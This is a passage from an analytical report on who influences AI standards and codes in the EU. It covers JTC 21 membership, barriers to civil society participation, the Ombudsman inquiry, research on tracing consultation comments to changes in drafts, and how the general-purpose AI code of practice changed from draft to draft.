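No comparable count exists for SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, whose standards JTC 21 often takes as a starting point. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify only some of its officers. A vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired the committee, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA convened several of its working groups. People active in both committees described SC 42 as almost exclusively Big Tech, but this is only their impression.

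The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) named more than 200 member organisations when it launched its AI safety consortium in 2024. Because NIST listed organisations rather than delegates, a company with ten people at the meetings and a university with one would each count once. The membership therefore can't be compared with the JTC 21 sample.

### What keeps people out

Galvagna (2023) interviewed experts from JTC 21 and civil society organisations for *Inclusive AI governance*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The AI Act was still a proposal at the time. She had few interviewees, partly because she too had trouble finding out who sat on the committee. Their accounts are now dated, but they explain how a formally open process can still exclude people.

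Galvagna's respondents mentioned lack of time more than any other barrier. A standard takes two to five years to develop, and closer to five in a new field such as AI. Civil society representatives said they had to attend nearly every meeting, starting with the dull early ones, or the other experts would disregard them later when settling disputed comments. Some national consumer groups missed meetings and lost their good standing under their national body's rules, and the body then ignored their contributions. Galvagna also surveyed a few people from civil society organisations that had relevant expertise but stayed away from the committee. Most were certain that their organisation couldn't spare the time, and none was certain that it could.

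The process was also hard to understand from outside. Mary Towers of Britain's Trades Union Congress called the jargon alone "a real barrier". But barriers had little to do with some groups' absence. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC asked a coalition of fifteen groups that specialised in AI policy how to reword the Act's vaguer requirements, and none sent her feedback.

The third complaint was industry's dominance. Giovannini described a standard on how hot the surface of a household appliance may get. ANEC had gathered evidence from burns hospitals that existing temperatures were unsafe, but the companies' experts preferred to keep them, in her view because safer materials cost more. In another case, a group mainly of five dominant lift manufacturers chose a colour contrast for lift buttons that was too low for people with poor sight, and the Commission refused to cite the standard. Both accounts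 come from the side that lost in the committee. They also concern products whose harms can be measured, which an AI system's effects on rights often can't be.

Without a success rate for companies, nobody can tell how badly ETUC and ANEC did in other reported failures. Philippe Saint-Aubin of ETUC found that his organisation's comments on a 60-page standard survived only in a single footnote, and ANEC once worked for six years to change one line. But David Filip, who convened an ISO working group on trustworthy AI, told Galvagna that even industry experts are lucky to get one to three lines of their own into the final text.

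Since 2023 the bodies without a vote have taken on more of the committee's work. ETUC chairs the inclusiveness task group, which it started with SBS, and ANEC now supplies a co-chair. According to the European Commission, ANEC has experts in all the working groups, and SBS convenes the one that handles risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ECOS mostly monitors the work. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which reached its twelfth edition in December 2025, is meant to help others take part by explaining what the European and international committees are doing.

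The old barriers remain, however. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that attending meetings while gathering her members' views was a full-time job. Someone at another non-profit waited nine months for access to documents. Dornier saw more participation in AI than in other fields but would not judge its effect until the national bodies had voted. Annex III organisations have no automatic right to attend SC 42, and she said they would need twice the resources even if they had one.

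The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000 towards their work on all standards, not only those for AI. Corporate Europe Observatory found that this funding was often insufficient, while the Commission's 2025 evaluation of the standardisation system concluded that it offsets most of the organisations' costs. Both may be right, because an organisation has costs only for the meetings it can staff. The evaluation also found that the long process, the expense and a shortage of skills still hamper these organisations.

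### What a year of attendance costs

Saint-Aubin's estimate allows a rough calculation. He told Galvagna that each standard takes between two and ten hours a month for meetings, reading and comments, with the higher figure applying when the group settles comments on a draft. Everything else in this example is an assumption:

- Each delegate follows five standards, one in each working group.
- A full-time working year has 1,600 hours.
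- The charity has five employees and sends one of them.
- The company has 100,000 employees and sends four, the number of current Microsoft employees in the LinkedIn sample.

| | Small charity | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per delegate in a year | 120 to 600 | 120 to 600 |
| Total hours | 120 to 600 | 480 to 2,400 |
| Share of all staff time | 1.5% to 7.5% | 0.0003% to 0.0015% |

At the upper end, the charity's delegate spends more than a third of the year on standards. The company puts in four times as many hours as the charity, but relative to staff size, the charity's time commitment is 5,000 times as large.

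The membership fee matters much less than the delegate's time. If that time costs €40 an hour, 600 hours come to €24,000. Travel to the plenary meetings might add €3,000 and a national body's fee €1,000, for a total of €28,000. All three prices are assumptions. Fees differ between countries, but a fee five times as high would raise the total only to €32,000. Waiving fees for charities would therefore leave most of the cost in place.

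The estimate is probably too low for an organisation like Giorgi's, which has to consult its members before it speaks. It also covers only a small part of JTC 21's programme, which had several dozen projects under way in late 2024. At the lowest rate of two hours a month each, thirty projects would take 720 hours a year.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory did not leave the matter at a report. It asked the Commission in May 2025 for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the minutes of one working group, and officials replied in August that they did not hold them. By then it had complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2025), the group lodged the complaint on 16 July, and inquiry 1974/2025/MIK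 opened on 26 September. (The Commission cites the same case as 2025/1974/MIK.)

The complaint rests on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and held that the Commission must monitor their preparation in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in letting people read them. Corporate Europe Observatory inferred that the preparation of the standards should also be open. It wanted the Commission to get the experts' affiliations and the minutes published, make consultants declare their clients, and secure a better balance of interests.

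When she opened the inquiry, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, said the Commission's earlier denial of responsibility for the process seemed hard to reconcile with recent case law. She asked the Commission thirteen questions, including how many members represented each kind of organisation.

The European Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It accepted that it must monitor the drafting and review the result, and pointed out that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. But a harmonised standard has legal effect only after it is cited in the Official Journal, so in the Commission's view drafts, agendas and minutes are not law and the 2024 judgment does not apply to them. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

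The Commission also rejected the idea of applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members have to declare that they have no conflict of interest. That would shut out every company that provides AI systems. This is a good objection to the conflict-of-interest rule, but not to the request for affiliations, because publishing the name of a delegate's employer would exclude nobody. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect the standards bodies' business model.

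In an answer attached to the reply, CEN and CENELEC cited their rule that working documents stay within the bodies that cooperate in the work. They said that a public website, a LinkedIn group and ETUC's newsletter, which then had about 500 subscribers, went beyond what they customarily offer. The public can learn from these what the committee is working on, but not who is doing the work.

In a letter of 30 April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho acknowledged the efforts at inclusiveness but was not satisfied on transparency. She noted that the Court had never decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants, and asked for a meeting by mid-June on whether the Commission could legally require more openness from the standards bodies. She concluded by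 asking the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) of 27 November, but such a request is not binding.

EN 18286, on quality management, is a practical example of the distinction between a standard and its preparatory papers. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) noted on 2 December that the Commission had cited it in the Official Journal, the first harmonised standard under the AI Act to be cited there. By the Commission's own argument, the standard is now part of EU law and people have a right to read it, but they still have no right to learn who wrote it.

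### Presence, influence and belief

The history of that quality management standard also shows that the number of participants on each side is a poor predictor of the outcome. An expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard for the European committee to adopt ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and also edited the corresponding project in JTC 21. Despite the business majority and the companies' editorial role, the experts agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where the AI Act required, and the Commission judged the international standard unsuitable. In the terms of the Advocacy Coalition Framework, legal authority outweighed numbers and expertise. The companies still gained something, because the dispute delayed the project by more than a year.

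Registered members also differ greatly in what they do. An officer of one national AI committee said that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. A count of members will understate a union's influence if one of those five is a diligent trade unionist, and will understate a company's by much more if it employs three of them. Filip told Galvagna that Saint-Aubin had shaped the agenda of his working group, although ETUC had one voice in it.

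A delegate's employer does not determine what the delegate believes. Galvagna found that technologists and civil society representatives largely agreed on one of the most contested questions, which was who should decide how much risk to people's rights is acceptable. Both groups thought lawmakers should set that threshold, not a technical committee. Filip, whose working group consisted mainly of people with an industrial focus, thought the stakes in AI were too high to leave out other perspectives.

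An employer can still determine what a delegate says in a meeting. One expert recalled hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realising that they all had the same line manager. A researcher would find broad consensus if they counted these people by country, but a single interest if they counted them by employer. Neither count would show whether the seven believed what they said or whether their comments changed the draft.

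## Which comments change a text: studies that trace input to outcome

Researchers find out whose requests end up in a standard by comparing the comments on one draft with the wording of the next. They record who sent each comment and whether it would make the text stricter or more lenient, then check the clause in the later version. A comment counts as successful if the clause changed as the commenter asked. Political scientists call this measure preference attainment because it records whether people got what they asked for, whatever the reason.

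### A worked example with ten comments

Suppose a draft code requires providers to have outsiders test a powerful model for four weeks before release and to publish a summary of the results. Companies send eight comments on the draft and charities send two.

| | Sender | Request | Purpose | In the next draft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company A | Test only models above a higher capability threshold | Weaken | Yes |
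| 2 | Company A | Let a separate internal team do the testing | Weaken | No |
| 3 | Company B | Delete the duty to publish a summary | Weaken | Yes |
| 4 | Company B | Cut the testing period to one week | Weaken | No |
| 5 | Company C | Change "must" to "should" | Weaken | No |
| 6 | Company C | Define "release" | Clarify | No |
| 7 | Company D | State which version of a model needs testing | Clarify | No |
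| 8 | Company D | Require testers to hold a certificate | Strengthen | No |
| 9 | Charity E | Make testers disclose payments from the provider | Strengthen | Yes |
| 10 | Charity F | Forbid release until the provider has fixed the faults | Strengthen | No |

The companies obtained two changes from eight comments (25 per cent) and the charities one from two (50 per cent). The companies therefore changed the text more, although success rates alone would make the charities look more influential. A group's total effect is its number of comments multiplied by its success rate. At the same rates, companies that sent 40 comments would obtain ten changes, and the charities could keep up only by writing more comments, which takes staff they may not have.

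Neither number measures how much a change matters. The higher threshold might exempt almost every model, leaving few testers with payments to disclose. Duplicate requests also inflate the count of successful comments. If Company B had asked for the higher threshold too, the companies would have had three successful comments but still only two changes. The drafters may also have decided to raise the threshold before they read any comments.

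### Comments on sustainability standards

*Effects of stakeholder input on voluntary sustainability standards* (Hamish van der Ven, 2022) applied this method to non-governmental standards for the social or environmental conditions of production. Like most AI standards, these work only if companies choose to adopt them. Van der Ven collected 7,945 comments from eight public comment periods that six standard setters held between 2012 and 2019, covering products from farmed trout to jewellery.

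Two research assistants coded the comments by hand, assigning each sender to one of nine categories and each comment to one of seven, according to its main purpose. A comment counted as leading to a change if the section it concerned had changed and the new text showed tracked edits or kept the comment's full meaning. Both assistants coded a sample of 794 comments, and their codes agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Van der Ven treats a match as strong evidence of correlation, but not as proof that the comment caused the change.

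Companies and industry associations sent 39 per cent of all comments, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) sent 11 per cent, and 40 per cent were anonymous. Industry sent about two-thirds of the comments with a known sender. A farming consultation by one standard setter, the Sustainable Agriculture Network, drew 6,844 of the comments, so the totals mostly reflect that consultation. Industry's average share across the standards was 48 per cent.

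Only 619 comments (7.8 per cent) matched a change, and success depended heavily on what a comment asked for.

| Purpose | Comments | Matched a change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken | 845 | 240 | 28.4% |
| Clarify | 1,799 | 256 | 14.2% |
| Strengthen | 519 | 42 | 8.1% |

(The article prints 605, 1,543 and 477 as the totals, but its percentages are right only if those figures leave out the successful comments.)

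Weakening comments were 1.6 times as numerous as strengthening ones and 3.5 times as likely to succeed, so they matched almost six times as many changes. They had the highest success rate at five of the six standard setters, so the farming consultation alone is less likely to explain the result.

NGOs and companies asked for weaker text about equally often, in 9.4 and 9.0 per cent of their comments respectively. NGOs asked for stronger text more often, in 14.4 per cent of their comments against 5.1 per cent for companies, but companies wrote so many more comments that they sent more strengthening requests in total. Some companies had a commercial reason for wanting stronger text. One jewellery business wanted stricter new criteria against buying from unregistered small-scale miners, and van der Ven presumes that it aimed to raise costs for smaller competitors.

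In van der Ven's regressions, comments from companies were less likely than others to match a change. This doesn't show that companies had less influence, because the regressions did not control for comments that simply supported the existing wording. Such a comment cannot lead to a change, and its sender gets what they want when the text stays the same. These made up 55 per cent of the companies' comments, compared with 7 per cent of the NGOs'.

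Van der Ven also reports that companies did better than others when they asked for a standard to be weakened. That result is doubtful because adding the effect to his statistical model barely improved the model's fit, and an effect as large as the one he reports should have improved it considerably. Also, 434 of the 845 comments asking for a weaker standard were anonymous, so nobody can tell whether they came from companies.

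Small and medium-sized firms were somewhat more successful than other commenters. Half of their successful comments weakened a standard and 2 per cent strengthened one. A consultation that brings in smaller businesses may therefore become more representative and still produce a less demanding text.

*A Comparison of Stakeholder Engagement Practices in Voluntary Sustainability Standards* (van der Ven, 2023), a follow-up on the same comments, compared industry-founded standard setters with those founded jointly by companies and NGOs. The industry-founded ones received more industry comments, but at both kinds, comments that sought to weaken or clarify a standard were more successful than others.

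### Why weakening comments succeed

Van der Ven's main explanation is that standard setters need adopters. Many standard setters depend on the fees that companies pay to use their logo, and a large retailer can bring in hundreds of suppliers by requiring them to get certified. A stricter criterion raises costs and may deter those companies. Drafters therefore have a reason to accept a request to weaken a criterion, whoever sends it, which would explain why the content of a request mattered more than its sender.

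Weakening comments may also be easier to act on. A drafter can follow "delete this criterion" as written, but has to invent a rule to satisfy "do more for workers." Van der Ven suggests that NGO staff who read a draft quickly, between other duties, tend to send broad priorities of this sort. He did not code how specific each comment was, so his data cannot separate this explanation from the first. Third, drafters may deliberately start with demanding text because they expect to concede some of it. If so, the success of weakening comments would partly reflect how demanding the first draft was.

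The need to attract adopters probably affects pledges and industry specifications most, because companies can ignore them with little legal consequence. It should affect the EU code less, because companies that refuse to sign must still meet the AI Act's duties. Comments that would weaken a text should have the least advantage in harmonised standards, at least on points the Act covers clearly, because these standards need the Commission's approval but not companies' signatures.

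### Does money predict success in government consultations?

Research on American federal rules is also relevant, because agencies there generally have to publish and consider the comments they receive. The studies that *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* reviews reach conflicting results. Early studies found little evidence that taking part gave businesses disproportionate influence. Yackee and colleagues later found, with more data, that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, did have disproportionate influence on final rules. Computational studies of large numbers of comments found at best weak links between what commenters asked for and what the rules contained.

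An agency's reply to a comment is a poor guide to whether the comment changed the rule. Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups, which Love attributes to agencies building a record that would stand up in court. Counting citations would therefore overestimate the influence of rich organisations.

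Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, compared the texts themselves on a much larger scale. They used language models to match 42.3 million comments from 2016 to 2026 with the provisions of proposed and final rules. Agencies took wording directly from 11 per cent of the matched comments on provisions they modified and from 26 per cent of those on provisions they added. They paraphrased another 12 and 32 per cent, respectively. In a blind review, human checkers confirmed 80 per cent of the direct borrowings. These rates are not comparable with van der Ven's 7.8 per cent, because they leave out comments on provisions that stayed the same. They also combine rich and poor commenters.

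Spangher and colleagues nevertheless think their data confirm the theory of information capture, because 63 per cent of industry's claims concerned economic costs and benefits, which agencies must assess. But this doesn't show that those claims influenced the agencies.

*Honest Brokers*, a study of 2,664 comments on AI policy, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. At equal length, comments from universities, public bodies, civil society and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. But trade associations usually speak for the same companies, and they cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual firms. Industry therefore supplies more evidence than the firms' own comments suggest. The citation counts also do not show which comments changed a rule.

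Lake draws on work by Dür and Bunea to argue that EU consultations favour organisations with money and technical expertise, but that these advantages do not automatically give them the outcome they want. He cites Tallberg and colleagues as evidence that shared beliefs also matter. Judging by its title, however, the only work by Tallberg in his bibliography studies what non-state actors wanted from AI regulation, so it is weak support for a claim about who got what they wanted.

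Money seems to help people take part and write usable comments, but to be a poor predictor of whether any one comment will succeed.

### Beliefs in the EU's 2020 AI consultation

Lake's own research, a master's thesis submitted at Leiden University in January 2026, starts from beliefs. It concerns the AI Act, a binding law. He claims that beliefs correspond to the Act, not that they influenced it.

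The thesis begins with the 440 position papers that organisations submitted to the European Commission's 2020 consultation on its AI White Paper, an early outline of policy. Lake kept the 326 that were in English and long enough to analyse. The language rule applied regardless of content, but groups that could pay for a translation were more likely to be included. The rule excluded, for example, a German-language paper from the Austrian trade union federation.

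He then searched each sentence for patterns that he had assigned to themes. "Certification", for instance, counted towards the standards theme. He gave more weight to sentences that made explicit demands than to descriptions, and added up the weights to profile how much each paper emphasised each theme. The k-means algorithm then sorted the papers into groups, placing each one in the group whose average profile it most resembled. Lake had to choose the number of groups himself, and settled on six as a compromise because his diagnostics did not point to a single best number.

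| Group, largest first | Main concern | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Technical governance | Workable rules, standards, risk assessment | Mixed, with companies and academic institutions most prominent |
| Rights | Discrimination, fundamental rights, democratic accountability | 43.5% NGOs, with about 14.5% each from academia and business |
| Innovation and competitiveness | Test facilities and other support for developers | Start-ups, innovation networks, business associations, some public bodies |
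| General or mixed | No dominant theme | Fairly balanced |
| Industry | Proportionate duties and legal certainty | 41.9% companies, 27.9% business associations |
| Medical and sectoral safety | Patient safety and fit with existing rules | Medical associations, health technology firms, patient groups |

Lake calls these groups coalitions but warns that they need not have coordinated, so they aren't advocacy coalitions in the ACF's full sense. Their membership only partly supports his claim that beliefs cut across types of organisation, because companies and their associations made up 70 per cent of the industry group.

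To compare the groups with official texts, Lake made the same kind of profile for the White Paper and for the final Act. He measured alignment by cosine similarity. For two profiles *a* and *b*, one multiplies their scores theme by theme, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of both profiles:

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ*aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ*aᵢ*² × √Σ*bᵢ*²)

The result is 1 if both texts emphasise the themes in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. Suppose there are only two themes, governance and innovation. A White Paper splits its emphasis evenly between them (0.5, 0.5), while the later Act is mostly about governance (0.9, 0.1). For a group with the profile (0.8, 0.2), similarity rises from 0.86 with the White Paper to 0.99 with the Act. For a group with the reverse profile (0.2, 0.8), it falls from 0.86 to 0.35.

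In Lake's results, governance themes took up a larger share of the Act than of the White Paper, and innovation took up a smaller one. From the White Paper to the Act, alignment with the text fell least for the technical governance group and most for the innovation and industry groups, with the rights group in between. The Act kept prohibitions and human oversight, but broader ethical language became less prominent. Lake interprets this as institutional filtering.

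The measure is doubtful for two reasons. The word "regulation" was one of the patterns for the governance theme, and the AI Act refers to itself as "this Regulation" throughout. Unless Lake removed that phrase when cleaning the texts, the governance score would have risen whatever the Act required. The profiles also measure how much a text discusses a theme but not which side it takes, so a paper that opposes certification at length could look very similar to a law that requires it.

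The thesis also contains inconsistencies. Lake writes that his rules classified about 9 per cent of sentences, but his appendix implies about half. In the caption to his alignment chart, lower values mean closer alignment with the Act, but in his discussion higher values do. His finding that concerned groups overlapped across sectors is therefore more reliable than his finding about which of them the Act resembles.

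### Testing the rival explanations

Van der Ven's results count against a simple version of business power, in which drafters favour a comment because a rich organisation sent it. They are compatible with a subtler version, in which drafters already want to keep companies on board. Companies would then benefit from comments that weaken the text even when NGOs or anonymous individuals send them, and comparing senders would miss this advantage. A better test of business power requires coding what each request would cost the largest firms, which van der Ven did not do.

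Institutional filtering is consistent with the fairly high success rate of clarifying comments, since a clearer rule is easier to apply. It does not explain why weakening comments did so much better than strengthening ones, unless the weakening comments were also more precise. Lake's results agree with the filtering prediction, but any measure that counted legal vocabulary would produce results that agree with it. Lake's results offer less support for business power, because the industry group lost so much alignment. But if a company persuaded legislators to drop a duty, its influence would not appear in the Act's themes.

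The evidence on shared beliefs is the thinnest. The ACF predicts that success depends on agreement with the core beliefs of those who decide. Lake shows that people with different employers can emphasise the same things, but neither he nor van der Ven measured the drafters' beliefs. To test the prediction, someone would have to interview the drafters before the comments arrive, then check whether they accept more comments from people who share their beliefs.

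### What comment records leave out

Some of the material needed to trace comments to outcomes in AI texts already exists. In 2022, for example, Amazon Web Services sent NIST a list of proposed changes to the second draft of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, with a comment on each. A researcher could check each proposed change against the final version.

Other drafters publish too little for anyone to trace comments to changes in the text. The working group behind *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) received more than 60 submissions on its draft and explained how it had used them, but did not say who had asked for what. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares what three governments did with comments on AI policy. Australia linked public concerns to specific measures. An American agency said it had listened but did not show how the comments had influenced its report.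 Colombia issued its final AI roadmap six days after the consultation closed and credited the public with improving it. However, the roadmap kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes.

Even a complete public record leaves out private lobbying. Van der Ven points out that standard setters talk informally with interested parties before a consultation opens, and that the first draft probably reflects those conversations. In the fictional example, Company A might have persuaded the drafters to raise the threshold before they published anything. It would then have no reason to ask for the change and might send a comment supporting the draft, so a coder would record that the company had obtained nothing.

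The record also omits what groups wanted but did not ask for. A charity may want outsiders to have the power to stop a release but ask only for a longer testing period, because it thinks the larger request is hopeless. If it gets the longer period, its measured success rate is 100 per cent. A company may say nothing about a duty that it is confident no drafter would propose. The clause on who can stop a release would then attract no comments and stay the same in every draft, just as it would if everyone had agreed with it.

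## How the EU code for general-purpose AI changed from draft to draft

The drafting of the EU code is better documented than that of most voluntary texts on AI. The chairs published three drafts before the final version, and in the second they added boxes explaining what they had changed and sometimes who had asked for it. Some of the companies' requests are also public, through campaigners and the German parliament's lobby register. These documents allow a comparison of what companies and rights groups wanted with what they got, even without the hundreds of individual comments.

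### Ten months and three drafts

The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts in September 2024, five as chairs or co-chairs and eight as vice-chairs. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert led the working group on transparency and copyright, and Matthias Samwald led the one on assessing systemic risks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the group on governance inside companies. About 1,000 people took part, including observers and officials from the Member States.

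The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) appeared on 14 November and drew 354 written submissions in two weeks. Three weeks after that period ended, on 19 December, the chairs presented the Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). They admitted that in the time available they had mainly clarified the text and added detail. They also warned that they "simply may not have addressed" unchanged passages yet.

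Participants sent 336 submissions on that version. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) followed on 11 March, about three weeks late, and the chairs took comments until 30 March. The AI Act required a finished code by 2 May, but the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties it covers took effect. According to ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the code has sections on transparency and copyright for all providers, and a section on safety and security for providers of models with systemic risk.

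### Unequal access to the chairs

Providers could also meet the chairs in their own workshops. The fullest account of these is Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), an investigation with the German campaign group LobbyControl, based on interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the reported invitees. Some European developers, such as Mistral AI, were also invited, according to the report.

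About 350 other organisations took part only in the working groups and plenary meetings. They submitted questions in advance on an online platform where others could upvote them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves, and there was no chat. Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19 said they could react to other speakers only with emojis. They sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot before the document under discussion had come out.

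These rules also made it hard to form a coalition. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. In the terms of the Advocacy Coalition Framework, her side had to find out who shared its beliefs before it could coordinate, while the large providers already knew one another.

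The chairs met with providers from the first draft onward, but workshops for civil society came late. On 11 March 2025, the European Commission wrote in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* that the chairs planned to invite civil society and downstream industry (firms that build on others' models) to additional workshops. According to van der Geest, the chairs told civil society at its one workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

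Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. Other organisations did outnumber developers, but a majority has little influence in a meeting where few of its members can speak.

*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded to the investigation by denying any "structural favouring" and saying that everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. His claim of equal opportunity is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcements, which describe dedicated workshops for providers. The Commission could have made a better case by citing Article 56 of the AI Act, which gives providers a larger role than other groups. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the Act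 had not obliged the AI Office to include civil society.

In the *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the European Commission also promised to share minutes of the provider workshops with all participants. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that this did not happen. If they are right, the other participants did not know what providers had argued to the chairs and so could not respond.

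Access seems to have narrowed further at the end. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote on 30 June that a few leading American companies had obtained bilateral meetings with the Commission and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. They were well placed to know, since Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official and Amin Oueslati works at The Future Society, which took part in the debate over the drafts. But they were writing an opinion article, and they name no specific meetings and cite no documents. Regnier's denial came two months earlier, so it does not address their claim.

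### The consultants who handled the comments

The AI Office contracted the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, to help run the process. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the three organisations prepared meetings, managed relations with participants, and reviewed or summarised written comments for use in the drafting.

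All three had ties to companies that the code would cover. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help introduce its AI assistant in French companies, and gave Wavestone a partner award at the end of 2024. Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS's corporate members included the same three companies, along with Apple and Meta, and it charged members between €15,000 and €30,000 a year.

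In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudsman about Wavestone and Intellera, which they accused of having a direct commercial interest in the rules (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). EU rules require the Commission to reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could affect its work. Wavestone would not describe its tasks, citing customer privacy, and did not answer questions about conflicts of interest. The other two did not respond, and neither did the Commission before the investigation was published.

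Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied conflict-of-interest rules for the European Parliament, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict. The Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants. He still thought the arrangement could be a political problem, and wanted to know whether the consultants had declared their ties.

The chairs had three weeks to act on 354 submissions, so whoever summarised the submissions for them could influence what they noticed. But nobody has shown that the summaries were slanted. A researcher could test this by comparing the summaries with the submissions, if the AI Office released both.

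### Eight criteria in four versions

The table compares eight criteria across the drafts and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the final code that applies to the most capable models. The details of the third draft come partly from participants who criticised that draft. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Criterion | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 | Result |
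|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of systemic risks | Six: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, discrimination | Five: automated research becomes part of loss of oversight | Four: discrimination goes | The same four | Kept, except discrimination |
| Fundamental rights risks | Discrimination on the list; providers "may identify" others, such as privacy | Discrimination on the list; "commit to considering" others | All "for potential consideration" | Providers must consider them, then judge which are systemic | Made optional, then partly restored |
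| Child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | An open question | Examples among the additional risks | In the optional appendix | Named among the risks to consider | Made optional, then partly restored |
| External evaluation before release | "Sufficient independent expert testing" | Only if the model may add risk or the provider lacks expertise | Required unless the model is "sufficiently safe" | Required, with exceptions for comparably safe models and failed searches for an evaluator | Weakened, then kept |
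| Public disclosure | Framework and model reports, with redactions | Model cards may replace reports | Only "where necessary" | Summaries, where necessary | Weakened |
| Incident reporting | Serious incidents and near-misses | Serious incidents; near-misses "encouraged" | Serious incidents; industry still objects to duties on near-misses | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days | Kept, but weakened for near-misses |
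| Protection of whistleblowers | Reporting channels and protection | Detailed duties from EU law | No retaliation; yearly notice to workers | Both become examples of a healthy risk culture | Strengthened, then weakened |
| Exemptions for smaller firms | Exempt from some copyright measures | More exemptions and simpler indicators | "Simplified ways of compliance" | Similar relief, extended to somewhat larger firms | Kept |

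The second draft of the code was stricter than the first in several places. It required providers to review their safety frameworks every six months instead of every year, and to offer outside researchers a "safe harbour", meaning protection from legal action if they test a released model in good faith. Few respondents had objected to the first draft's much vaguer measure on outside access, but companies objected once the chairs spelled out what that access involved.

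More of the losses came in the third draft, which dropped all key performance indicators, the parts of the second draft that were easiest to check. Under one of them, outside assessors were to get access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request. The chairs said they had sharpened the reporting commitments to compensate. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025), a legal news summary, described the change as a move from prescriptive rules to expected outcomes, with more room for providers to decide how to achieve them.

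A protection that was weakened in the code can still exist in law. The final code mentions non-retaliation only as an example, but companies still cannot retaliate freely, because the AI Act applies the EU directive on whistleblowers to breaches of the Act. The third draft went further than that law by protecting workers who gave the authorities information about systemic risks, whether or not they thought anyone had broken a rule. Public disclosure has no similar protection in law, because the Act requires providers to give the AI Office information but not to publish a safety report.

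### What the chairs said about their changes

The boxes in the second draft are the closest thing to a published record of why the text changed. Ten of them cover the governance commitments, from internal responsibility to public transparency. Of these ten, four mention providers as a source of the objections the chairs were addressing, and none mentions civil society. The others refer to "stakeholders" or "respondents" in general, or give no source.

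In two of those four cases the chairs eased a duty and gave providers' objections as the reason. They moved the deadline for a model's safety report from before the release decision to the moment of release, because providers feared that an earlier deadline would imply a need for approval. They also relaxed the publication requirement because providers found it too burdensome and thought it went beyond the Act. On external evaluation, the chairs described a dispute between providers, who thought strict mandates premature in a young field, and others, who insisted on mandatory testing before release. The chairs' compromise limited the duty to cases where a model might add risk or the provider lacked expertise.

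This record suggests that the chairs took providers' objections seriously, but it cannot show that they ignored everyone else. For example, they restated the main duties on whistleblowing at length after a "variety of stakeholders" asked them to.

The boxes also do not always describe the text accurately. The chairs wrote that they had eased disclosure by allowing companies to redact sensitive commercial information, but the first draft already allowed this in almost the same words. The change that did ease disclosure was accepting model cards, the shorter descriptions that companies commonly publish with a new model, in place of full reports. The American agencies in Love's study also often cited comments without changing the rule, so a drafter's account of what a comment achieved has to be checked against the text.

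### How discrimination left the list

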